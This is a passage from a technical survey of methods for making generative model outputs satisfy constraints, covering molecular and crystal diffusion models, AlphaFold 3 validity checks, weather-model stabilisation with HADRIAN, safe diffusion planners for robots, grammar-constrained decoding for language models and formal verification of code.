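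*Mirror diffusion*, which Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced in the same year, maps the allowed region to a space with no boundary. For example, a concentration x between 0 and 1 becomes y = ln(x/(1 − x)), which can be any number. An ordinary diffusion model generates y, and the inverse formula x = 1/(1 + exp(−y)) always gives a value between 0 and 1. Because the mapping moves the boundary to infinity, the model can produce concentrations close to 0 but never exactly 0.

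Both methods suit simple regions such as boxes. The minimum distances between hundreds of atoms define a far more complicated region, and there is no convenient formula for stretching it.

### Torsion angles instead of coordinates

A molecule's bond lengths and bond angles vary little, and most of its flexibility comes from rotation around single bonds. *Torsional diffusion*, which Jing, Corso and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore generates only the angles of these rotations, called torsion angles. A conventional chemistry program supplies a starting structure with realistic bonds, and the diffusion model adds and removes noise on the torsion angles, which wrap around at 360°. For a 25-atom molecule with six rotatable bonds, the model generates six angles instead of 75 coordinates.

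Rotating part of a molecule around a bond cannot stretch a bond, bend a ring or reverse a chiral centre, but it can make that part collide with the rest of the molecule or with the protein. DiffDock generates torsion angles together with the ligand's position and orientation, yet about a third of its well-placed poses failed the PoseBusters checks. Torsion errors also displace atoms more the farther they are from the bond's axis. An error of 10° moves an atom 8 Å from the axis by about 1.4 Å.

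### Symmetric crystals and fixed motifs

Exact crystal symmetry is an equality constraint, so small errors in free coordinates break it. In *DiffCrysGen*, Mal, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion model with no built-in symmetry. Of its valid, unique and novel crystals, 38% had no symmetry beyond the repetition of the unit cell.

A model can avoid this by generating only the independent atoms and using the symmetry to place the rest. Suppose a unit cell has a mirror plane at position 0. An atom at 0.2 must have a copy at −0.2, while an atom exactly on the plane needs no copy. Sites on and off the plane therefore belong to different classes, which crystallographers call *Wyckoff positions*. The model chooses a class for each atom and any coordinates that the class leaves free, and a program adds the copies.

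Three diffusion models use this idea differently. DiffCSP++ takes the symmetry and the classes of sites from a known crystal and generates the elements, the free coordinates and the cell dimensions. SymmCD generates the independent atoms together with the symmetry of each site. WyckoffDiff only assigns elements to classes of sites, so another program has to find the exact coordinates.

A symmetric crystal can still be invalid, because an atom just beside a mirror plane nearly overlaps its own mirror image. In Betala and colleagues' benchmark, SymmCD produced valid crystals less often than DiffCSP, which doesn't build in crystal symmetry.

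*Structural Constraint Integration in Generative Model for Discovery of Quantum Material Candidates* (Okabe, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCIGEN, which fixes part of a crystal instead of its symmetry. The fixed part is a pattern of magnetic atoms, such as triangles or honeycombs, that can produce unusual magnetic states. SCIGEN adds noise to the desired pattern and, before each denoising step, overwrites the corresponding atoms and cell dimensions with this noisy copy. The model generates the rest. This guarantees the pattern without retraining, so SCIGEN is, strictly speaking, a sampling method.

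Okabe and colleagues generated 7.87 million crystals, and about 790,000 passed a screening for charge balance, density and predicted stability. They ran quantum-mechanical calculations on 26,000 of these, and just over half reached an energy minimum within 150 steps. They also give a proof that SCIGEN samples the original model's distribution, restricted to crystals with the pattern. In general, though, overwriting is only approximate, because the early steps arrange the other atoms around a very noisy copy of the pattern. The pattern is also no longer guaranteed once the atoms are free to move, and most of SCIGEN's honeycomb crystals lost it in Cai and colleagues' relaxation tests.

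### Symmetric distributions and valid samples

Many networks for molecules are *equivariant*, meaning that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. If the starting noise has no preferred direction, a diffusion model with such a network generates a structure and its rotated copies with equal probability. This symmetry applies to the distribution and does not constrain any individual sample. Two overlapping atoms still overlap after a rotation, so an equivariant model can generate the same invalid structure in every orientation.

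Equivariance can reduce validity if it includes reflections. The model is then equally likely to generate a molecule and its mirror image, unless its input specifies the handedness.

### AlphaFold 3 and raw coordinates

Google DeepMind later removed built-in geometry from its protein models, but AlphaFold 2, which is not a diffusion model, relied on it. AlphaFold 2 placed each amino acid as a rigid unit and described its side chain with torsion angles. This built in much of the local chemistry, but the model still needed carefully tuned penalties during training to make its structures chemically plausible.

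In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced these units and angles with a diffusion model that generates the coordinates of every atom. The old representation was awkward to extend to ligands and other molecules that are not chains of amino acids, and simplifying that part of AlphaFold 2 had reduced accuracy only modestly. They argue that denoising at low noise teaches the network local geometry, so individual samples have well-defined bonds even when the overall arrangement is uncertain. They left out equivariance because the model did not need it.

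The new model handles many more kinds of molecule, but nothing in it guarantees valid geometry. Abramson and colleagues run it from several random starting points to get the correct handedness and avoid slight clashes. Tests by Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues showed that this is not always enough.

However, the old representation would not have prevented most of the errors in those tests. These errors were clashes between chains, and rigid units and torsion angles constrain the geometry within a molecule but don't keep separate chains apart.

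### When to build a constraint in

Banad and Sharif (2026), in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, argue that generative models for chip production should satisfy physical constraints by construction. An almost valid chip layout is unusable. Filtering out invalid layouts may require a slow simulation for each check, and it leaves the model just as likely to produce more of them. They expect built-in constraints to outperform filtering wherever an output must be valid to be usable, but their opinion article does not test this.

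The evidence from fluids and molecules suggests that building in a constraint works best when the law is simple, fixed and known before training. Incompressibility, for example, applies to every sample of an incompressible fluid and can be enforced with an exact projection. A rule that applies to only one project is easier to add during sampling.

The law must also hold exactly in the data. Li and colleagues note that their method does not cover approximate or statistical constraints. In Subramaniam and colleagues' weather model, for example, hydrostatic balance failed as a hard constraint but worked as a soft penalty.

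A built-in constraint also guarantees only what it describes, so Banad and Sharif still require an independent simulation or a test on the production equipment before a generated design goes into use.

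## Filtering and repairing finished samples

A user who cannot change a model or its sampler can still check each finished sample with a separate program, then discard or repair the ones that fail. This works with any generator, including one available only through a website.

### Rejection sampling and its cost

Rejection sampling generates samples until one passes the check. If the model's density at a valid sample x is p(x) and a share P of all its samples pass, the density of x among accepted samples is

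p(x) + (1 − P) p(x) + (1 − P)² p(x) + … = p(x)/P

Rejection sampling draws from the model until a sample passes a validity check. A valid sample can be returned on the first try, the second try and so on, and adding these probabilities gives 1/P times its original probability, where P is the chance that a draw passes. This factor is the same for every valid sample, so the result is exactly the constrained distribution. The check can be any program and doesn't need gradients, but it must be correct.

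Resampling until a sample passes takes 1/P tries on average, where P is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 70% that is 1.4 tries, and at 1% it is 100, with a 37% chance that the first 100 all fail. An exact equality constraint has a pass rate of zero, so the loop never ends. Allowing a tolerance lets it end, but it can still take many tries. The channel model whose total varies by 0.02 units needs about 25 tries to get within 0.001 of the correct total and about 250 to get within 0.0001.

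*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* argues for steering the sampler instead of filtering its output because a filter can't find a valid structure that the model almost never generates.

### Why retries help less than expected

The pass rate P usually differs from one input to the next. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 produced no valid structure in five attempts for 26% of the CASP15 targets. If every attempt at every target had the same independent chance p of passing, then (1 − p)⁵ = 0.26, so p would be about 24%. Ten more attempts would then leave fewer than 2% of the targets without a valid structure.

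Measured pass rates are higher than that. On a test set of 541 complexes, the Boltz-1 team checked the structure that each model ranked highest out of five. The pass rate was 58% for AlphaFold 3, 43% for Boltz-1 and 27% for Chai-1. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of passing, only about 1% of targets would fail five times in a row. The comparison is rough because the test set is different. AlphaFold 3's ranking also favours structures without clashes, so a randomly chosen attempt probably passes less often.

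Hard targets can explain both numbers. If 26% of targets never pass and the rest pass on 78% of attempts, the average pass rate is 58%, and 26% of targets have no valid structure after five attempts. More attempts would not help those targets.

Boltz-2 may be close to this extreme. Figures from Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues imply that 133 of the 416 targets in four benchmarks had no valid structure in five attempts. For another experiment, they collected every target from these benchmarks with at least one invalid structure, which gave 134 targets. The two target lists may differ slightly, but if this description of the selection is exact, almost every target either passed all five times or failed all five times. If every target had been equally likely to fail on each attempt, nearly all 416 would have had at least one invalid structure. However, the team may have selected only targets with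 no valid structure and described the selection loosely.

One likely cause of clustering is that the attempts are not fully independent. Co-folding models can run the largest part of the network once per complex and reuse its output for every attempt, so an error there affects them all. The model may also have learned an error that it makes every time, which another attempt won't fix. Nearly all amino acids in natural proteins have the left-handed "L" form, and *HighRes_Builder* reports that AlphaFold 3 consistently turns right-handed "D" amino acids into L ones, even when the input specifies the D form.

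Clustering also raises the number of tries needed. If half of the targets pass 90% of the time and half pass 1% of the time, the hard half need an average of 100 tries each. The average across all targets is then about 51 tries, not the two or three expected from the average pass rate of about 45%. A program that stopped after ten tries per target would finish almost all of the easy targets but only about a tenth of the hard ones, so its output would contain too few of the hard ones.

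### Ranking by confidence

A filter may reject every candidate, while a ranking always returns the top one. AlphaFold 3 lowers the confidence score of structures with clashes, which moves them down the ranking but does not correct them, so if all five candidates have clashes, the top-ranked structure still has them.

Confidence scores can also miss physical problems. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* tested AlphaFold 3 on protein sequences with deliberately harmful mutations. On average, up to 40% of the amino acids could change before the predicted fold clearly did, and the confidence scores were similarly insensitive. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that a real protein with that sequence would hold the predicted shape.

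### Selecting the best of many

Picking the highest score from many candidates favours candidates whose quality the score overestimates. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best score out of 100 is then, on average, about 3.5 above the mean score, but that candidate's true quality is only about 1.8 above the mean quality.

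A pass/fail check has the same weakness. Suppose it passes every valid sample and, by mistake, 2% of invalid ones:

| Share of the model's samples that are valid | Share of accepted samples that are valid |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0% | 0% |

In the last row, a program that keeps generating samples until one passes will accept an invalid sample after 50 tries on average. A pass is the weakest evidence of validity on the hardest targets, which also need the most retries. Loose limits make such mistakes more likely. Buttenschoen and colleagues chose their limits so that real structures would pass, and a long search could return a pose that only just satisfies them.

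In drug discovery, chemists use docking programs to score hundreds of millions or billions of candidate molecules, then make and test some of the best-scoring ones. The programs do not generate the molecules. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes false positives, molecules that rank well but are inactive, as a persistent problem of this method.

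Searching more candidates can still be worthwhile if the score is informative enough. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared a screen of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million against the same receptor. The larger screen found more potent molecules and had a higher hit rate among its best-scoring molecules. The evidence is limited because the researchers had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller screen.

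### Energy minimisation of proteins and ligands

Repair changes a failed sample instead of discarding it. The usual tool for molecules is a *force field*, a formula for the energy of an arrangement of atoms, with terms that grow when bonds stretch, angles bend or atoms overlap. A program moves each atom slightly in the direction that lowers the energy and repeats this until the energy barely changes. AlphaFold 2 used this kind of procedure to remove violations from its predicted proteins.

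Energy minimisation is very effective against severe overlaps. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues calculated the energy of contacts between unbonded atoms in Boltz-2's structures for CASP16. The mean was about 212,000 kilojoules per mole for each unit of the chain, but the median was only 250, so a few overlaps accounted for almost all of the mean. After 100 steps of minimisation, the mean and the median were both about 146.

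Minimisation may also reduce one error by introducing another. Suppose an atom has to move 0.5 Å to escape a clash, but a bond ties it to a neighbour that cannot move. If the force field models the clash and the bond as equally stiff springs, the atom moves 0.25 Å. Half of the overlap remains, and the bond is 0.25 Å too long.

Repair can also make a structure less accurate. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues ran Phenix, a standard geometry-minimisation program, on Boltz-2's structures for 42 CASP16 targets without ligands. The share of valid structures rose from 60% to 88%, but average local accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.385 to 0.363. The loss was largest for the best predictions, averaging 0.052 for structures that started above 0.7, with no loss for those that started below 0.4. Phenix relies on a general library of ideal bonds and angles, which contains no information about how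 a particular protein folds, so it can move atoms away from positions that the network predicted well. Correcting clashes during sampling avoided this loss.

Wrong handedness is harder to repair by relaxation. A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy in isolation, and to change from one to the other, the atoms must pass through a flat, high-energy arrangement. This may be why Jiang and colleagues found that relaxation removed most clashes but left problems with handedness.

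Ligands need extra preparation because a force field must have parameters for each new molecule. Phenix could not generate these parameters for the ten CASP16 targets with ligands. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues consider relaxation impractical for large numbers of mixed complexes.

A repair program can instead look for the nearest structure that satisfies a list of constraints. *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) does this by going through the list 20 times, moving only the atoms involved in each constraint. A complex with 7,082 atoms has about 13 million constraints, but each takes very little computation. On the PoseBusters set, the repair moved atoms by about 0.19 Å on average.

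This repair made every CASP15 structure valid and preserved accuracy when used as a separate step after Boltz-2. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues found that repeatedly applying their own projection to finished structures reduced accuracy somewhat, but they tested only targets that were difficult for Boltz-2. Repair also cannot add structure that the generator missed. When the Gauss–Seidel team sampled from an unmodified network in just two steps, one repaired protein passed all the checks but was missing a helix.

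Any repair can also change how often each kind of sample appears, as when a program turns every tangled molecule into a chain.

### Relaxing crystals

To relax a crystal, a program calculates the forces on the atoms and the stress on the unit cell, using quantum mechanics or a learned potential. It then adjusts the atomic positions and the cell until the forces nearly vanish. This can repair a rough generated structure, as it did for many of ADiT's crystals in the benchmark by Betala and colleagues.

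Relaxation does not change which elements the crystal contains, so it cannot fix unbalanced charges. It can also remove a feature the user asked for, as it did with most of Cai and colleagues' kagome crystals. Different samples may relax into the same crystal or into a known one, so tests for uniqueness and novelty should come after relaxation.

In a perfectly symmetric crystal, the forces on the atoms are symmetric too, so relaxation may leave the structure on an energy ridge, with a more stable arrangement just to one side. Moving the atoms slightly at random before relaxation can reveal this.

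### HADRIAN and the warning before a weather model fails

Repair matters more when each output becomes the next input, because an uncorrected error then affects every later step. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case called HADRIAN. The team tested it mainly on FourCastNet 3, a probabilistic weather model that is not a diffusion model. FourCastNet 3 forecasts six hours at a time and usually breaks down within a year when it runs freely.

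All 20 uncorrected runs, started from four dates in 2021, ended in numerical failure. The hydrostatic residual was calculated as a possible warning sign. It is the difference between the thickness of each layer of air and the thickness implied by the layer's temperature and humidity. D is the root mean square of this residual over the whole globe and 12 layers. In ERA5 data from 2000 to 2015, D stayed between 83 and 145 m²/s². The alarm threshold is 157 m²/s², which corresponds to a height error of about 16 metres.

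In all 20 runs, D crossed the threshold at least 58 days before the program crashed, with a median of 66 days. At the crossing, global average temperatures still looked normal, with a median error of about 0.1 K both near the ground and at 100 hPa. Twenty days later, the air at 100 hPa was 2.7 K too cold. The usable warning is shorter, because the near-surface temperature was typically more than 10 K off after 29 days.

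The imbalance was largest over the tropics between 50 and 100 hPa, in the lower stratosphere. Kasteleyn and colleagues had checked only the layer between 850 and 500 hPa, where this problem would not have shown up.

HADRIAN works as follows:

1. Let the model predict the next state and calculate D.
2. If D has never exceeded the threshold in this run, pass the state on unchanged.
3. After the first crossing, correct every state before the model uses it as input.

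The central correction, hydrostatic adjustment, keeps the predicted temperature and humidity and changes the heights of the pressure levels between 50 and 300 hPa. Each step moves them at most a tenth of the way towards balance. At that maximum rate, a 20-metre mismatch would shrink to 18 metres after one step and about 7 after ten, if the model added no new imbalance. The target is the small residual typical of ERA5 for that place and season rather than zero, because the calculation uses only two levels per layer and gives a non-zero result even for a balanced atmosphere.

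Two limits apply only when needed. One gradually reduces tropical winds at 50 hPa that are too strong for the time of year, and the other does the same for abnormal temperatures near the ground.

All 20 corrected runs lasted two years. Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with the same settings on 20 runs from 2023, a fairer trial because they had found the warning sign in the 2021 runs. Across both tests, all 40 runs lasted two years with correction and none did without it. Each corrected run was identical to its uncorrected partner until the alarm, so the correction accounts for the difference.

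They also removed parts of the method and repeated the 2021 runs:

| Correction | Runs that lasted two years |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 20 of 20 |
| Without the surface temperature limit | 20 of 20 |
| Hydrostatic adjustment only | 9 of 20 |
| Without the wind limit | 8 of 20 |
| Without hydrostatic adjustment | 0 of 20 |
| None | 0 of 20 |

Imbalance contributes to the failures but does not fully explain them. An excessive tropical jet formed in 12 runs, and all 12 failed without the wind limit, even with hydrostatic adjustment on. Wang and colleagues don't know what causes the jet or the imbalance. When the model received corrected inputs, its next predictions mostly stayed balanced, which suggests that it makes unbalanced predictions mainly when its input is already unbalanced.

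The corrected runs also kept realistic weather. Those from 2021 retained 93% to 94% of the storm variability in ERA5. Their global average temperature near the ground was 0.14 K too low, compared with 0.44 K too low for the runs from 2023. The correction makes each step take about 8% longer. Five further runs lasted 50 years, but there were no uncorrected runs for comparison. The limits come from the climate of 2000 to 2015, so such runs cannot follow global warming. Wang and colleagues did not test how well the corrected model makes seasonal forecasts.

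### HADRIAN on GenCast and FuXi

Wang and colleagues adapted HADRIAN to five other models, but made only one corrected and one uncorrected two-year run for each. The uncorrected run of GenCast, the diffusion model among the five, failed in its tenth month, while the corrected run followed the seasons for about 20 months and then cooled sharply. The adaptation also limited GenCast's winds, temperatures, moisture and small-scale energy. These limits were essential, because with hydrostatic adjustment alone the run ended after 157 days, sooner than with no correction. A single run of each kind is weak evidence, but it suggests that the method can delay the failure of a diffusion model without preventing it.

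The correction failed on FuXi, which is not a diffusion model. It kept D below the threshold until day 152 instead of day 26, but after a year the global temperature near the ground was 12.9 K too low, compared with 1.0 K in the uncorrected run. The correction restored one balance but did not stop FuXi from losing geostrophic balance, or its surface conditions and total mass from drifting.

The alarm can trigger for a model that would keep running without correction, and it can miss serious errors. Aurora, another of the five models, crossed the threshold after 351 days and stayed above it, yet ran for the full two years without correction. Pangu-Weather became far too cold and lost most of its seasonal cycle in the Arctic, but because its heights and temperatures fell together, its residual never reached the threshold and HADRIAN would not have intervened.

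## Enforcing rules a program can check: robot motion and structured text

Guidance, projection and filtering need only a constraint function, which can describe physics or encode a *specification*, a statement of what a system must or must not output or do. "Stay half a metre away from every shelf" and "write the reply in valid JSON" (a standard data format) are specifications that a program can check. Robot planners based on diffusion models can use the earlier methods almost unchanged. Most language models instead write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, but constraining them raises the same problem of keeping valid outputs in the right proportions.

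### Control barrier functions in diffusion planners

A diffusion planner generates a robot's whole path at once. Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the path as a list of future states, called waypoints, and denoises the list as if it were an image. The robot carries out only the first step of each path before the planner generates a new one from the robot's current state. The training loss does not penalize collisions with obstacles.

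Control engineers have long used *control barrier functions* to keep machines out of forbidden regions. A barrier function b(x) is positive when the state x is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. If the state moves with velocity u, the movement must satisfy

∇b(x) · u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which b changes, so the rule limits how fast the safety margin can shrink. Suppose b is the distance to a wall in metres and α(b) is 2b. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away. At the wall, it must not move any closer. If b is −0.5, the robot must move back towards safety at 1 metre per second or more.

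Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, applied this rule to the denoising process instead of to physical motion. The velocity u becomes the movement of a waypoint during one denoising step:

1. Take an ordinary denoising step and record how it moves each waypoint.
2. For each waypoint, find the closest movement to this one that satisfies the barrier rule.
3. Move the waypoints accordingly.
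4. Repeat until no noise remains.

If the network moves a waypoint towards the wall at a rate of 0.5 when the rule allows 0.2, the program reduces the rate to 0.2 and doesn't change any sideways movement. The waypoints start as noise, so many begin inside obstacles, and the rule pushes them out during sampling.

In maze tests, the finished paths satisfied the constraints to within a millionth of a unit. However, each denoising step took 0.107 seconds instead of 0.007, and the average score fell from 1.02 to about 0.8. Scores varied widely between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The method also requires the constraints to be specified in differentiable form. Gradient guidance scored about 0.5 and still broke the constraints.

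### Local traps

Applying the barrier from the start of sampling can break a path in two. If the noise places one waypoint to the left of an obstacle and the next to the right, both can get stuck against its edges. Every waypoint is then safe, but the path jumps across the obstacle, so no robot can follow it. Xiao and colleagues proposed two versions of SafeDiffuser that relax the rule early in sampling to avoid these *local traps*. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) tested all three versions in a maze and still found traps in 69% to 100% of the paths.

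SafeFlowMatcher separates the two jobs. It first generates a complete path with no constraint, usually in one large step, and then corrects that path under the barrier rule. The correction also removes violations in a finite time. If a violation y shrinks at the rate εy^ρ, with ρ below 1, it disappears after a time of

y^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 10, a violation of 0.25 is gone after 0.1 units of sampling time. With a linear α, as in the wall example, the rule guarantees only exponential decay, which never reaches zero.

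SafeFlowMatcher produced no traps in 100 trials and scored 1.63, compared with 1.44 to 1.51 for the versions of SafeDiffuser. Yang and colleagues also report that it generated a path in 0.023 seconds with four correction steps, while SafeDiffuser took 1.208 seconds with 256 denoising steps. With 256 correction steps, SafeFlowMatcher takes 1.209 seconds, so the speedup comes entirely from needing fewer steps.

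Constrained sampling can also keep several robots from colliding. *Constraint-Aware Diffusion for Scientific Applications* summarises results from Fioretto's research group, which developed Projected Diffusion Models. On crowded maps with nine robots, the group's method SMD succeeded in 96% of tests, compared with 27% for the best competing method. A successor combines diffusion with a conventional route planner for multiple robots. It handles up to 100 robots and took 12 seconds on a task that took SMD 254 seconds.

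### Safe plans that fail in execution

Checking the waypoints does not establish that the robot will follow them. Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, measured both in simulation. In one test, a one-legged hopping robot had to keep its body below a height limit. SafeDiffuser, SafeFlowMatcher and a third barrier method, SafeFM, all produced plans that respected the limit, but the robot broke it in 60% to 99% of runs. (The paper's running text gives 46% to 85%, which doesn't match its table.)

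Their own planner, SafeStreamingFlow, generates the path one state at a time while the robot moves. An ordinary controller turns the next state into a command, and the barrier rule adjusts that command just before the robot carries it out. Because intermediate sampling states no longer need correcting, a path of 512 states and 256 sampling steps requires 512 small optimisations instead of about 131,000.

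The table also includes results from a simulated warehouse, where Jang and colleagues compared the planners with two classical search algorithms, RRT* and A*. Planning times are per path.

| Planner | Hopper: runs that broke the rule | Warehouse: runs that broke the rule | Warehouse: reached the goal | Warehouse: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | 85% | 19% | 34% | 7.8 s |
| SafeFM | 60% | 19% | 37% | 8.7 s |
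| SafeFlowMatcher | 99% | 11% | 38% | 4.1 s |
| SafeStreamingFlow | 0% | 1% | 51% | 2.6 s |
| RRT* | – | 0% | 56% | 3.4 s |
| A* | – | 0% | 41% | 0.4 s |

In the warehouse, the barrier calculation added only about 0.07 seconds per path. Without it, the same planner reached the goal in 54% of runs and broke the rule in 17%. But RRT* reached the goal more often than any of the learned safe planners and never broke the rule. Unlike the learned planners, RRT* had an explicit map of the penalties for different routes.

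A barrier guarantee applies to a model of the robot, so it can fail on the real robot if the model is wrong. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 0.5 metres away. If the brakes in the model slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it stops within 0.4 metres and the plan is judged safe. If the real brakes manage only 3 on a wet floor, the robot needs 0.67 metres and hits the wall. An obstacle missing from the map can also cause a collision, because b doesn't include the distance to it.

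When Jang and colleagues tested their method, SafeStreamingFlow, on one simulated racing track, every plan satisfied the barrier, but the car still broke the rule in 20% of runs, compared with 97% without the barrier. In that test, the planner did not use the car's measured position to update the path. The guarantee also requires a safe command to exist at every step, which Jang and colleagues do not prove. In their largest maze, the program occasionally found no safe command.

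Both teams tested only in simulation. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) tested *D-SafeMPC* on a physical robot arm as well. It guides denoising with barrier functions and refines the path at every step with model predictive control, which uses a model of the robot to optimise the next few moments of motion. They report better safety and success rates than earlier methods, but the guarantee still depends on the robot model.

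### The bias of grammar-constrained decoding

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random in proportion, and repeats. A *grammar* is a set of rules that defines which complete texts are valid, such as the rules of JSON or of the database language SQL. *Grammar-constrained decoding* enforces it as follows:

1. Find every token that could still lead to a valid text.
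2. Set the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and pick a token.

Masking makes every finished text valid, but it can badly distort how often each valid text appears. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.9, or B, with probability 0.1. After A, the model would write a valid text only 1% of the time, and after B it always would. Masking allows both tokens because each has at least one valid continuation. The model therefore still picks A 90% of the time, and masking then forces it into a continuation that had a 1% chance. Without masking, only about 8% of the model's valid texts would start with A.

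The constrained distribution weights each token by its chance of ending well:

P(token | valid) ∝ p(token) × P(valid ending | token)

This gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B, so only 0.009/0.109, or 8.3%, of the valid texts should start with A. The factor that masking leaves out corresponds to the second term of the exact constrained score for diffusion models, and it is just as hard to calculate because it depends on every possible continuation.

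*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives another example, in which a model assigns equal probability to 17 valid strings of zeros and ones. Only one of them, 00000, starts with 0. With masking, the model generates that string half the time instead of one time in 17.

### Correcting the bias

Rejection sampling gives the right proportions. In the example with A and B, 10.9% of unconstrained texts are valid, so it takes about nine tries on average to get a valid one. In 2024, Park and colleagues introduced a faster method called *grammar-aligned decoding*. Their algorithm, ASAp, records each invalid text it generates and subtracts that text's probability, so the model cannot generate it again and the valid texts keep their relative probabilities.

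*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp works well when a few errors make up most of the invalid probability, but slows down when there are many, because it has to find each one first. ASAp takes an average of 1.9 tries to produce the first valid text if A has a single invalid continuation, but 8.6 if A has 99 equally likely ones, which is hardly better than rejection sampling.

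*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) starts from a valid text and repeatedly revises it. Each revision cuts the text at a random point and writes a new ending with grammar-constrained decoding. The program accepts or rejects the new version based on its probability under the original model and under the masked decoder. In the example, the program always accepts a change from A to B, but accepts a change from B to A only 1% of the time. After enough revisions, 8.3% of the texts start with A. Stopping early still gives a valid text, but some of the original bias remains.

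*Sequential Monte Carlo* methods develop several candidate texts in parallel. After each token, they multiply each candidate's weight by the share of probability that remained after masking, then copy candidates with high weights and drop those with low ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of steering language models, and Feynman-Kac steering applies the same idea to diffusion.

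With 100 candidates, about 90 start with A and 10 with B. At the next token, masking removes 99% of the probability after A and none after B. The A candidates then have a total weight of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 and the B candidates 10, so A's share falls to 8.3%, which is the correct share. Small groups work less well. With four candidates, there is a 66% chance that all of them start with A, and copying them cannot then produce a B. Overall, the method would return a text starting with A about two thirds of the time with four candidates and 13% of the time with 32.

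Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied the method to conditions on meaning as well as grammar, in experiments that included molecule design. Any program that scores a partly written text can contribute to the weights. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) used such programs to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model include chosen grammatical constructions in dialogues for language learners. With four candidates, the method met the targets more often than a model fine-tuned for the task. With eight, it beat an earlier method of guided decoding, and with 32, it beat a combination of fine-tuning and guided decoding. These results don't show whether valid texts appeared in the right proportions.

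Another option is to retrain the model. *GrammarRL* (2026) leaves masking on during training and rewards the model for good complete texts. The model can learn to avoid tokens like A that lead to poor endings, but training then maximizes the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, instead of matching the original model's constrained distribution.

### Constrained diffusion language models

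Some language models use diffusion. They start from masked or random tokens and fill in or replace them over several steps, in any order. The network gives a probability for every possible token at every position, so a program can apply a constraint to a draft of the whole text.

Cardei and colleagues introduced *constrained discrete diffusion* in 2025. Tokens have no in-between values to move through, so the method projects their probabilities instead. At each step, it looks for the closest set of probabilities that satisfies the constraint, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If a position has probabilities of 50% for "red", 30% for "blue" and 20% for "green", and the rule forbids "red", the closest allowed distribution is 60% "blue" and 40% "green". Masking gives the same result for a simple ban like this. Projection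 has an advantage for rules about the whole text, such as how often a word must appear.

According to the summary by Fioretto's group, the method had no violations on tasks that required counting or particular words, while an unconstrained diffusion language model failed 54.5% and 97.5% of the time, respectively. It also generated 392 new molecules that met a non-toxicity condition, compared with 108 for the unconstrained model. Two extensions followed in 2026, one that enforces rules on program code and one that adds a tree search over alternative token choices. Even with no violations, the method may produce some kinds of valid text too often and others too rarely, a distortion that projection often causes in physical models.

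### Formal specifications for code

A grammar can ensure that a program compiles, but not that it does the right thing. *Formal verification* checks a program's behaviour against a mathematical specification. Someone writes the specification, and someone else or an AI model writes a proof that the program satisfies it for every allowed input. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

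Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

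The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs replace these trials with a guarantee for every input below a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, and assume a model of the processor and operating system. As with the robots, the guarantee depends on that model being accurate. It also covers only crashes and similar failures, so a compression library could pass even if it lost the contents of every file.

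In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but experiments support their argument. For *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) recreated a published system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On a standard set of 164 small programming problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs made no formal statement about what the result should be, so the checker had verified little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification.

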